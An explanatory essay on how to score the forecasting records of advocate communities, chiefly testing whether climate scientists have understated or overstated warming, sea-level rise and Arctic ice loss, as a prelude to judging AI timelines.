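# The forecasting records of climate, population and nuclear-risk communities, and what they suggest about AI timelines

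## What would show that a community's forecasts lean one way?

Forecasts of a large danger often come from the people who worry about it most. Many climate scientists who project future warming also press governments to cut emissions, and many nuclear experts who estimate the chance of a nuclear war also campaign for disarmament. A *cause-advocate community* is a group whose members both study or forecast a danger and urge action against it. Outsiders deciding how far to trust such a group's warnings need to know whether its forecasts tend to err in one direction.

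To find out whether a community's forecasts lean one way, one has to compare them with what happened. Knowing the forecasters' motives is not enough, because someone can have a reason to exaggerate and not do it, or have reasons to both exaggerate and understate. People may exaggerate a warning if their grants, donations, book sales or standing in a movement depend on it. Fear of ridicule can lead them to understate it, since a scientist who announces a disaster that fails to arrive may not be believed the next time. Critics have long accused climate scientists of inflating threats to win media attention and funding, while Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that these scientists lean toward the less alarming estimate.

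Three communities have records old enough for that comparison. Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since about 1970. The population-bomb movement of the 1960s and 1970s, whose best-known figure was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, warned that population growth would outrun the food supply and cause mass famine. The nuclear-risk community formed around scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, and its members have warned since 1945 of nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons.

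The AI safety community is a fourth group, made up of researchers, forecasters and campaigners who think that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Its members produce many of the best-known *AI timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, ideally with a probability for each date. They are most concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can yet check those forecasts in full, but the records of the three older communities offer indirect evidence about which way such groups err.

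### Which statements an analyst can score

A *projection* states what will follow if certain conditions hold, such as how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a given path. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2021) separates projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions, such as those about economies and technology, that may not come true. The assumed paths are called scenarios, and the IPCC's *Glossary* for its later synthesis report says they are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

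A *dated forecast* is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a given date. An example is "There is a 30 per cent chance that some country will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2040."

An *urgency signal* is a public statement that conveys how pressing a danger is without giving a probability or a date. The Doomsday Clock is a famous example. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the clock closer to midnight than ever before, but did not give the probability of any event by any year.

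Anyone who wants to count hits and misses first has to sort the statements into projections, dated forecasts and urgency signals. An analyst can score a projection after finding out which conditions held, and a dated forecast after the date has passed. An urgency signal shows how worried its makers were, but no event could prove it wrong, so it can't be used to test their accuracy. In practice, urgency signals and dated forecasts are easy to confuse. A campaigner who says that famine is coming "soon" has sent an urgency signal, and one who says "within ten years" has made a dated forecast, but a decade later most people will remember both as predictions.

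### Telling a lean from bad luck

A forecast's *direction of error* is whether it overstates, by being more alarming than what happened, or understates, by being less alarming. *Directional bias* is a tendency to err in the same direction across many forecasts. One miss is very weak evidence of bias, because any honest forecaster will miss sometimes. The simplest way to look for bias is to average the errors, keeping their plus and minus signs.

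Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, predict the peaks of the same five floods, in centimetres above the normal river level. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Flood | Actual peak | Ada's forecast | Ada's error | Ben's forecast | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 230 | +30 | 212 | +12 |
| 2 | 150 | 125 | −25 | 158 | +8 |
| 3 | 180 | 200 | +20 | 195 | +15 |
| 4 | 240 | 210 | −30 | 245 | +5 |
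| 5 | 130 | 135 | +5 | 140 | +10 |
| Average | | | 0 | | +10 |

Ignoring signs, Ada misses by 22 centimetres on average and Ben by only 10. Ben is the better forecaster, even though he is the biased one. Ada's misses are large but cancel out, as random errors tend to do. A villager who knew Ben's record could improve his next forecast by subtracting 10 centimetres, but could not correct Ada's forecasts this way.

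An average error has to be larger to count as bias when the errors scatter widely or there are few of them. It is usually compared with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number. Ben's standard error is about 1.7 centimetres, so his average of +10 is nearly six standard errors from zero. Ada's is about 12 centimetres, so if her average had also been +10, chance could easily have produced it.

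This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, but within a community they rarely are. If fifty members rely on the same model and all predict the same famine, their forecasts amount to roughly one test.

For dates, the subtraction is reversed. Someone who expects a disaster in 2030 that arrives in 2035 has overstated by five years. Until the event happens, we can learn that some forecasts were too early, but not that any were too late. An interim tally of missed dates will therefore look like overstatement even for a group with no lean.

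### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasters give probabilities, and a probability other than 0 or 1 is never simply right or wrong. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, set out a way to grade such forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its common modern form, the *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's original version also added the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles every score, so it ran from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1.

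Brier was trying to stop forecasters from playing the system, that is, from announcing something other than what they believed because it would earn a better grade. His score removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

A forecaster gets her lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. Any other forecast raises that score by the square of the difference. Someone who thinks a famine is 10 per cent likely but announces 30 per cent adds 0.04 to her expected score. For rare events, the penalty for exaggerating is close to zero. Inflating a 1 per cent belief to 5 per cent adds only 0.0016, and an analyst would need a very long run of forecasts to notice.

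Squaring also removes the sign of each error, so the Brier score measures accuracy but not direction. Comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events occurred can reveal a lean. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts in this way. When the stated chance was 80 per cent or more, it rained about half the time, so the forecasts overstated the chance of rain at the top of the scale. However, the 85 forecasts were divided among five bands, which left few in each.

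### Three traps in reading a record

An analyst who treats a conditional forecast as unconditional will count errors that the forecasters did not make. In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published three projections of global temperature. Scenario A assumed relatively high emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Scenario B, which Hansen's team considered perhaps the most plausible, lay between them. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) found that A and B projected more warming than occurred and C projected less. They then compared warming per unit of *forcing*, the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the planet's energy balance. By that measure A and B agreed with observations. C still did not, which the researchers attributed to a limit of the method when assumed forcing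 differs so sharply from actual forcing. Of the 17 projections they examined, 10 matched observations on temperature alone and 14 matched after the correction for forcing.

The correction can excuse errors that should count against forecasters. A critic at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, replied in *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be* that the 1988 model had substantially over-forecast warming, and pointed out that Hansen had called Scenario A "Business As Usual". That label matters because forecasters who tell the public to expect a scenario have forecast the scenario as well. It is fair to score that forecast, as long as it is scored as a view about emissions, separately from the climate physics.

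A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it, which makes it a *self-defeating forecast*. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the pattern in 1936. The economics site Econlib, in its biography of him, uses population as the example, saying that warnings of mass starvation helped to spur the advances in farming that then made starvation unlikely. Counting such a warning as an ordinary miss penalises the forecaster for being useful. But anyone whose predicted disaster failed to arrive can claim this defence, so it needs evidence that people acted because of the warning and that their actions were large enough to change the outcome. Forecasters who said in advance that nothing could avert the disaster cannot use it.

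Memory distorts the record too. People remember alarming forecasts that failed, but hardly anyone remembers reassuring forecasts that failed or dull ones that came true. Suppose a community has made 100 forecasts, of which 80 were close, 10 were too alarming and 10 were too mild. A critic who lists only the 10 alarming misses is reporting them accurately, but readers will conclude that the community always exaggerates. An admirer could just as honestly list only the 10 mild misses and give the opposite impression.

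A reviewer can avoid cherry-picking forecasts by setting the rule for inclusion before looking at the results. Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and the forcing behind them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added those of the first three IPCC reports. Judged on temperature alone, seven of the 17 projections failed. Four were too warm and three too cool, which is too even a split to show a lean. Someone who had heard only about Hansen's Scenario A would have guessed that the projections leaned warm.

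### Belief and public statement

Even a clear lean in a community's forecasts doesn't show whether its members hold a biased belief or hold an accurate one and publish something else.

Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were more pessimistic than those in recent IPCC assessments. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described a pressure to exaggerate. He wrote that scientists owe the public every caveat but need dramatic statements to get any coverage, which he called a "double ethical bind". Critics often quote his line about scary scenarios as if it were advice, but the full passage ends with his hope that scientists will be both effective and honest. In 2023, as Grist recounts, the climate scientist Patrick Brown published an essay titled "I Left Out the Full Truth to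 Get My Climate Change Paper Published". Shanklin's remark and Brown's essay show that a published number can differ from what the scientists behind it believe, and that they may know this. They don't show how common such gaps are, since the first is one man's impression and the second concerns a single paper.

One way to check whether forecasters deliberately slant their public forecasts is to compare those forecasts with what the same people say in an anonymous survey, or in a contest where Brier scoring gives them a reason to be candid. The result affects what an outsider should expect next, because a deliberate slant will probably last as long as it is rewarded, whereas new evidence can correct a mistaken belief.

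### Sooner is not the same as worse

For AI, "more alarming" usually means "sooner". A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2030 has overstated if it arrives in 2040 and understated if it arrives in 2027. But a *short timeline*, one that puts the stated capability within a few years, is a different claim from a high risk. The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given year is roughly the chance that such AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. A forecaster who puts these at 80 per cent and 2 per cent gets a risk of 1.6 per cent, while one who puts them at 20 per cent and 50 per cent has a longer timeline but gets a risk of 10 per cent.

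The record of AI timelines can therefore test only one of the two factors. Short timelines also suit people who don't want to sound an alarm, such as a founder raising money on the promise of powerful AI soon. This makes an early date weaker evidence of an advocate's exaggeration than an inflated death toll would be.

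## Have climate scientists understated climate change?

Brysse and colleagues compared climate projections with what followed and concluded in 2013 that scientists tended to understate the effects of greenhouse gases. Hausfather and colleagues also compared projections with outcomes, and in 2020 they found no systematic error in either direction. Much of the disagreement arises because Hausfather's team tested only global temperature, while Brysse's team also considered sea level, ice, rainfall and storms.

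### The case for understatement

Brysse and colleagues gathered reviews that other researchers had published between 2007 and 2009, rather than scoring the projections themselves. In the first, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared projections from the IPCC's 2001 report with measurements. The IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Global temperature rose by 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the projected range.

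*The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review by an international group of scientists, put sea-level rise at 3.4 millimetres a year, about 80 per cent above past IPCC projections. The upper ocean had taken up 50 per cent more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations suggested, and in 2007 the Arctic's summer sea ice shrank below the IPCC's worst-case projection. Temperature rose by 0.19 °C per decade, in line with the models. The group found no quantity that climate scientists had overstated.

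Brysse and colleagues also noted that no IPCC projection up to that time had included the warming caused by thawing permafrost, the permanently frozen ground of the far north. Permafrost holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. As it thaws, it releases greenhouse gases, which cause more warming and more thawing. Leaving out this effect probably makes the projections understate warming, but nobody has yet measured an error that it caused.

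Some of the evidence they gathered suggests that scientists did not always understate climate change. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. extended Rahmstorf's comparison to all the IPCC reports published by then. The first report, from 1990, had projected more warming than occurred, and its middle projection for sea level was also too high. Sea level rose faster than the second and third reports projected. The temperature projections of the three later reports, taken together, were in line with observations.

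Hurricanes also fit the hypothesis poorly. In 2007 the IPCC judged it more likely than not that human activity had contributed to an increase in intense storms in some regions since 1970. Three years later, ten experts with a wide range of views could not say whether the changes went beyond natural variability, and in a later special report the IPCC had only "low confidence" in a human contribution. Brysse and colleagues considered these differences small, but the 2007 judgment was more alarming than the later ones.

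The number of reviews makes their case look stronger than it is. They conceded that the studies covered only a small part of climate projections, and that the quantities were chosen because they were prominent in public debate. They also acknowledged that *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* used much of the same data as Rahmstorf's team, so its agreement with them adds little evidence. The comparisons also covered short periods, such as the 14 years of sea-level measurements, and scientists now have well over a decade of further data.

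### How temperature projections turned out

One of the earliest projections of global warming was also one of the most accurate. In the early 1970s, when measurements seemed to show a slight cooling, John Sawyer of the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, projected that the world would warm by 0.6 °C between 1969 and 2000. *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather 2017), an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, puts the observed warming between 0.51 and 0.56 °C.

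The larger test by Hausfather and colleagues is more useful than a single success. Of the 17 projections they examined, 10 matched observations, and 14 did after they corrected for forcing.

The correction depends on separating two steps in a projection. A modeller first assumes a path for forcing, and the model then calculates how much the planet warms in response. Scientists measure forcing in watts per square metre (W/m²) of the Earth's surface, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 W/m². A projection can therefore be wrong because emissions differed from the modeller's assumption, or because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to a given forcing.

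Hausfather and colleagues isolated the second kind of error with a quantity called the *implied transient climate response*. It converts the observed or projected warming into the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide, if temperature kept rising in proportion to forcing:

implied response = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

Suppose a model projects 0.9 °C of warming while forcing rises by 1.5 W/m². Doubling CO₂ adds about 3.7 W/m² of forcing, so the model's implied warming per doubling is 3.7 × 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.2 °C. If the world actually warms by 0.6 °C while forcing rises by only 1.0 W/m², the observed figure is 3.7 × 0.6 ÷ 1.0, which is also about 2.2 °C. The projection overstated warming by half, but the whole error came from the assumed emissions, because the model responded to forcing just as the real climate did.

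Hansen's 1988 Scenario B overstated the warming that followed by about 54 per cent, and its forcing rose 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed roughly 21 per cent too much for each unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues still counted the model's warming per unit of forcing as consistent with observations, because their test required only that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference include zero, and the uncertainty in the measurements was large enough that it did.

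The remaining 21 per cent is probably not all noise. Hansen's 1988 model had a *climate sensitivity* (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of 4.2 °C, while the IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C. The excess forcing came mostly from methane and halocarbons, industrial gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments restricted many halocarbons under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to protect the ozone layer. That policy made Scenario B too warm, but the scenario was not a self-defeating forecast, because the policy was not a response to Hansen's warning.

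Errors can also cancel each other out. Several modellers in the 1970s assumed that the air warms immediately when forcing rises, but the ocean absorbs much of the heat and delays the warming, so their models responded too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Together, the two errors produced temperature projections that were about right. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection passed the temperature test for this reason but failed the corrected test.

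The three projections that failed after the correction also show no sign of bias in either direction. Mitchell's model responded too strongly, and a 1971 model by Rasool and Schneider responded too weakly. The third, Hansen's Scenario C, hardly counts because the method doesn't work for that scenario.

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who co-wrote the study, presented its results as a success for the models in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). Pielke replied in the comments that the study confirmed his long-held view that Hansen's forecasts predicted too much warming. He also reposted a complaint from 2008 that the 1988 projections and the first four IPCC reports could not all have been right, because they disagreed with one another.

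Pielke was right about the temperatures that Hansen projected, and Schmidt was right that most of the models responded to forcing about as strongly as the real climate did. The complaint about disagreement is also partly justified, because natural swings in temperature over short periods are large compared with the warming, so quite different projections can all be consistent with the observations. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The score for the IPCC's 2001 report could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98.

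The IPCC's projections matter most for judging climate scientists' forecasting record, because they are the ones governments read. Hausfather's 2017 analysis compared the warming rate projected in each IPCC report with observations up to 2016.

| IPCC report | Projected rate compared with observed rate |
|---|---|
| First (1990) | 17% too high |
| Second (1996) | 28% too low |
| Third (2001) | 14% too low |
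| Fourth (2007) | 8% too high |
| Fifth (2013) | 9% too high |

The figure for the fifth report adjusts for a difference between observations and models. Thermometers at sea measure the temperature of the water, while modellers usually report that of the air above it, which warms faster. Without the adjustment, the fifth report's projection looks 16 per cent too high.

The five errors average about 2 per cent too low, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so they give no evidence of bias in either direction. The table makes the projections look somewhat better than they were as forecasts, because most of the comparisons start in 1970 and so include decades that the modellers already knew about. The errors are also not fully independent, since each generation of models builds on the last.

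The table also shows that the result depends on which report is tested. Rahmstorf's team tested the 2001 report, one of the two that projected too little warming. The 1990 report projected too much, mostly because the IPCC assumed that forcing would rise 55 per cent faster than it did. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this, the report's projection matched observations.

### Sea level and the ice sheets

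Sea-level projections have a worse record, though some of the errors don't show in the totals. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes how the geologist Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared projections from the IPCC's second report with satellite measurements. The IPCC had projected a most likely rise of almost 8 centimetres over the following 30 years, and the satellites measured 9 centimetres.

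An error of a little over a tenth is small for a projection made with crude models, but part of the accuracy came from errors that cancelled, as with the models of the 1970s. The IPCC had understated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total fell only about 1 centimetre short, its figures for everything else, such as the expansion of warming seawater, must have been more than 1 centimetre too high combined.

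The ice-sheet error arose because scientists in the mid-1990s knew little about how warm ocean water could melt the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the seabed. Ice has also flowed from Greenland into the sea faster than they foresaw.

Törnqvist's result seems to conflict with the claim in *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* that the sea was rising 80 per cent faster than projected. One reason is again that the two comparisons use different reports. The older projection of eight centimetres in 30 years is about 2.7 millimetres a year, well above the rate of under 2 millimetres that Brysse and colleagues took from the 2001 report. The two rates cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but the newer projection seems to have been less accurate.

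High-end estimates of sea-level rise have also moved back and forth. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018) collected upper projections for this century, meaning the high end of each study's range. In the 1980s these were between 1.3 and 1.8 metres. By 2007 they had fallen to between 0.6 and 0.9 metres, and since 2013 they have ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 metres. Individual studies generally gave higher upper figures than the IPCC. The paper suggests that the IPCC may be more cautious because it works by consensus, or that the gap may arise simply because different studies report different percentiles. Nobody can score these projections until much later in the century.

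Newer projections may have corrected the old error. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* tested the IPCC's 2013 projections region by region against satellite data for 2007 to 2022. After natural swings were filtered out, observations fell inside the 90 per cent range across 96 per cent of the ocean. The projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, chiefly melted ice, which earlier reports had underestimated. Fifteen years is a short test, but the result counts against the idea that the IPCC always understates the effect of melting ice.

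Sea-level rise is still speeding up. Satellite measurements show an average rise of 3.4 millimetres a year since 1993 and about 3.8 since 2018. According to IGCC, a project that updates the IPCC's main indicators every year, the sea is now rising more than twice as fast as in the late twentieth century. An average over past decades therefore understates the current rate, which is one reason to compare each projection with measurements from the same years.

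### Arctic sea ice

Sea ice gave Brysse and colleagues some of their most striking evidence, but that part of their case has held up worst. Ice extent at the end of the Arctic summer has roughly halved since satellite records began in the late 1970s. It fell to record lows in 2007 and 2012, and anyone comparing models with observations then would have concluded that the models melted the ice too slowly. A few scientists even predicted that the first ice-free summer would come before 2020, but it did not.

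Arctic sea ice loss then slowed. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) reports that ice cover in September, when it reaches its yearly minimum, shrank by 0.29 to 0.35 million square kilometres per decade between 2005 and 2024, depending on the data set. That is four to five times slower than between 1993 and 2012, and not statistically distinguishable from no decline. Ice volume, which also depends on thickness, had hardly changed for at least 15 years.

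The team then checked whether climate models could produce such a pause. Modellers often run the same model many times with slightly different starting conditions. The runs have the same greenhouse gases but different weather and ocean currents, so the spread among them shows how much difference natural variability can make. On average across the models, nearly 20 per cent of runs had a September slowdown at least as marked as the real one, with individual models ranging from zero to about 40 per cent.

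Slow changes in the oceans are the most likely cause of the slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss. England told Mongabay, in *No new record low for Arctic sea ice loss in 2025* (2025), that the slowdown had appeared in every month of the year, whereas atmospheric effects usually last only some months. Without human emissions, he said, the ice might have grown substantially between 2005 and 2024. He expects the slowdown to end (England, 2025, *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*). The models suggest about an even chance that the pause in September ice loss will last another five years, and one chance in four that it will last ten.

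Natural variability can exaggerate melting as well as hide it. England and colleagues cite several studies that found it contributed at least as much as human influence to the steep losses of the 2000s. Part of what Brysse and colleagues counted as understatement was therefore due to natural conditions that happened to be bad for the ice. An analyst who looked only at 2005 to 2024 would conclude that the models had overstated the loss, since over 85 per cent of them had faster human-driven loss than the decline that satellites observed.

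*Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan, Silvano and Josey, 2026) found that the 20-year winter decline became statistically significant again once the winters of 2025 and 2026 were included. The winter peak in early 2025 was 0.93 million square kilometres below the previous year's, the largest such drop in the satellite record. The 2026 peak was slightly higher but still the second lowest ever measured. The 2025 drop was larger than at least 95 per cent of comparable changes in the models, though a few runs produced one as large. These winter results do not settle the September trend, and the summer minimum of 2025 set no new record.

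Arctic air temperatures are stronger evidence that scientists understated climate change. Naomi Oreskes, one of Brysse's co-authors, wrote about this in Scientific American's *Why Scientists Got the Fast Pace of Arctic Warming Wrong*. A Finnish-led team had found that the Arctic warmed nearly four times as fast as the whole planet between 1979 and 2021. Few climate models had produced a gap that large. In one well-regarded set of simulations, from the Max Planck Institute in Germany, no run produced as much Arctic warming as actually occurred.

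Natural swings affect a four-decade trend less than a ten-year trend in sea ice. But Oreskes herself listed other explanations for the gap between models and measurements. Weather stations are sparse over the Arctic Ocean, so the observations could be wrong, and researchers define the edge of the Arctic in different ways. She used the case to argue that scientists still play down the threat, but we can't tell from the gap whether caution caused it.

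### Hot models and the dispute over acceleration

The most recent large error in climate modelling was an overstatement. The IPCC's 2021 report drew on CMIP6, the sixth round of a project in which modelling centres around the world run their models on shared scenarios. Some CMIP6 models had climate sensitivities above the range of 2 to 5 °C that the IPCC considered very likely. England and colleagues found that nearly every model could produce a pause in September ice loss like the real one. The exceptions included two of these high-sensitivity models, UKESM1-0-LL from Britain and CanESM5-1 from Canada, in which greenhouse gases melted so much ice that natural variability never offset the loss.

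The IPCC noticed the problem before it published its 2021 report. Its scientists adjusted their warming projections to fit past temperatures and other evidence about climate sensitivity, rather than simply averaging the models. The hot models therefore did not inflate the report's main projections, although researchers who used them without a correction could still overstate future warming. A community that always exaggerated would be unlikely to set aside its most alarming numbers, as the IPCC did. But if the hot models turn out to be right, the adjustment could be an example of the caution that Brysse and colleagues described.

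James Hansen thinks the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC estimates. In 2025 he and his colleagues published *Global warming has accelerated: Are the United Nations and the public well-informed?* They estimated sensitivity at about 4.5 °C and argued that scientists had underestimated the cooling effect of aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Many of them come from burning coal and ship fuel. As countries clean up their air, aerosols offset less of the warming from greenhouse gases.

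If Hansen is right, past temperature projections were accurate partly because errors cancelled out, much as they did in the 1970s. Modellers would have underestimated both how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much aerosols cool it, which would give roughly the right temperature while the air stayed dirty. Their projections for a future with cleaner air would then be too low. Hausfather and colleagues' test of past projections cannot rule this out, since, as Schmidt noted, the real size of the forcing is still uncertain, mainly because of aerosols.

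Until recently, scientists disagreed about whether warming had sped up. The planet had warmed at a fairly steady 0.2 °C per decade for decades, and single hot years, such as those with a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific), made any change of pace hard to see. In *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun from the temperature record. The resulting rate is 0.35 °C per decade since 2015, as Tandon (2026) reports in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*. Foster, a statistician, called the acceleration strong and statistically significant in the American Geophysical Union's release *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade*.

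Other climate scientists were more guarded. RealClimate (2026), a blog written by climate researchers, said there was "some evidence for acceleration" but that the method for removing natural influences was imperfect. It still described the study's estimate that warming would reach 1.5 °C by about 2030 as reasonable. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) used methods close to the IPCC's and put human-caused warming at 0.27 °C per decade over 2016–2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. That range includes both the old rate and Foster and Rahmstorf's new one. The two studies also measured slightly different things, so their results do not contradict each other.

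Independent evidence indicates that the planet is gaining heat faster. Its energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving for space, has more than doubled since 1976–1995, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. Forster and colleagues attributed the high rate of warming to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker aerosol cooling. Their explanation partly overlaps with Hansen's but doesn't require his high climate sensitivity.

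However, an acceleration suggests that scientists understated warming only if it exceeds what they projected. Climate models also warm faster when greenhouse gases rise and aerosols fall. In *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*, a release from Rahmstorf's Potsdam institute, PIK, he and Foster describe a rising rate of warming as within the scope of current models. The campaign group Scientist Rebellion reports in *Global warming is accelerating* that Hausfather similarly finds the speed-up largely consistent with simulations in which emissions grow slightly and aerosols clear quickly.

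So even two researchers who argue that warming has accelerated do not claim that it has gone beyond the range projected by models. Hansen's charge that scientists have understated climate change also depends on his claim about climate sensitivity, which ten years of temperatures can't settle. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 report out of their main analysis because the ten years after it were too short and noisy a period for useful conclusions. The decade since 2015 deserves the same caution, particularly given what happened to judgements about Arctic ice that were based on a few extreme years.

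### Did the field "get it wrong"?

The claim that scientists understated climate change is much more widely known than the evidence for it. In November 2019 the *New York Times* published an opinion article by the writer Eugene Linden, "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong". Linden argued that researchers had long thought of climate change as distant and slow, and that events had proved them wrong.

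Several scientists who reviewed the article rejected this claim in *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, published by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. Linden had written that in 1990 the IPCC expected climate change to arrive at "a stately pace". Alexis Berg, then at Harvard, quoted the IPCC's actual projection that temperature would rise by about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued as usual. That was faster than the warming of the following decades.

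Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, objected that Linden had picked projections that proved too low and left out those that were accurate or too high, such as an informal estimate by Hansen and others in 1979 that the world would warm by about 3 °C by 2035. Summer Praetorius, a geologist, added that Linden should have tested climate scientists' projections of long-term changes rather than treating individual heatwaves and hurricanes as failed predictions, because nobody can forecast a particular storm decades ahead.

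The reviewers had a professional interest in defending their field, which makes their concessions more telling. Berg agreed that scientists had at first underestimated how fast Arctic sea ice and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would melt, because they knew little about these systems and made very cautious predictions. Peter Neff, who studies glaciers, said that the IPCC had struggled to represent the possibility of a rapid collapse in West Antarctica, even though the glaciologist John Mercer had warned of one in *Nature* in 1978.

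Projections of global temperature have been about right, with errors in both directions. Projections of ice loss and sea-level rise have more often been too low, most clearly for the ice sheets before about 2007. This record supports a narrower claim than either Linden's or that of critics of climate science. In 2001, someone correcting the IPCC's projections for bias would have had good reason to raise the one for sea level, but no good reason to change the one for temperature. Raising newer sea-level projections in the same way could make them less accurate if Camargo's finding about added water holds up.

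## Why would scientists understate a danger they worry about?

The IPCC's older projections of ice loss were too low, even though scientists who worry about melting ice sheets would seem to have every reason to stress the danger. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency to understate *erring on the side of least drama*, and they think the culture of science is part of the cause. They argue that scientists fear overestimating a danger more than underestimating it.

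### How caution could become understatement

One explanation is that scientists value restraint, objectivity and calm, and judge one another partly by these qualities. A forecast of several metres of sea-level rise provokes an emotional response, which most scientists feel is out of place in their work. They therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one, and leave some well-supported but dramatic findings out of their summaries.

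A researcher makes a *Type 1 error*, or false alarm, by accepting an effect that is not real, and a *Type 2 error*, or miss, by overlooking one that is. Researchers often accept an effect only at 95 per cent confidence, which limits false alarms but allows more misses. Brysse and colleagues report that some statisticians consider Type 2 errors missed opportunities rather than errors.

Some simple arithmetic shows how fear of false alarms could keep an honest scientist quiet. Suppose she thinks a danger is real with probability *p*, and must either warn the public or say nothing. A warning costs her *F* if the danger is not real, and silence costs her *M* if it is. Warning is the better choice for her only when

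*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm would hurt a scientist's reputation four times as much as a miss, she will warn only when she is more than 80 per cent sure of the danger. For the public, a missed danger may be four times as bad as a false alarm, in which case they would want a warning whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. A scientist who is 60 per cent sure will then say nothing about a danger the public would want to hear about, even though her estimate is sound. Publishing the 60 per cent estimate would solve the problem, but many assessments don't give a probability for every outcome.

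A high bar for new claims can lead scientists to overstate a danger as well as understate it, because it makes them slow to revise what they already believe. Brysse and colleagues note that scientists tend to keep an accepted value, such as a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, until strong evidence contradicts it. That value may be too high or too low, so this reluctance should slow corrections in both directions. But when the accepted view is that little will happen, as it was for the Antarctic ice sheet in 2001, reluctance to change it will usually produce understatement. This would fit the record of climate projections, which erred in both directions on temperature and more often erred low on ice loss.

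Group procedures can add to the effect. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a 2019 Scientific American article by members of the team behind the book *Discerning Experts*, gives the example of a panel where most scientists think an answer lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can agree on 1 to 10, so the panel reports only that range. The team calls the wish to speak with one voice *univocality*. Many scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing.

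Leaving out claims that scientists can't agree on would also remove unusually low estimates, so it makes the result too mild only when they disagree mostly about how bad things could get, as they often do with climate risks. The effect should be stronger in official assessments than in ordinary research, because an assessment panel has to agree on a text by a deadline, while a university scientist can win attention by disagreeing with famous colleagues.

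Brysse and colleagues used the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that scientists are restrained even without political pressure. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a giant meteorite had caused it, although no industry had anything to lose. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". The example suggests that earth scientists dislike dramatic explanations, but it concerns an explanation of the past, and Brysse and colleagues chose it knowing that the dramatic idea had been accepted. A fair test would also have to count the many dramatic ideas that scientists reject correctly.

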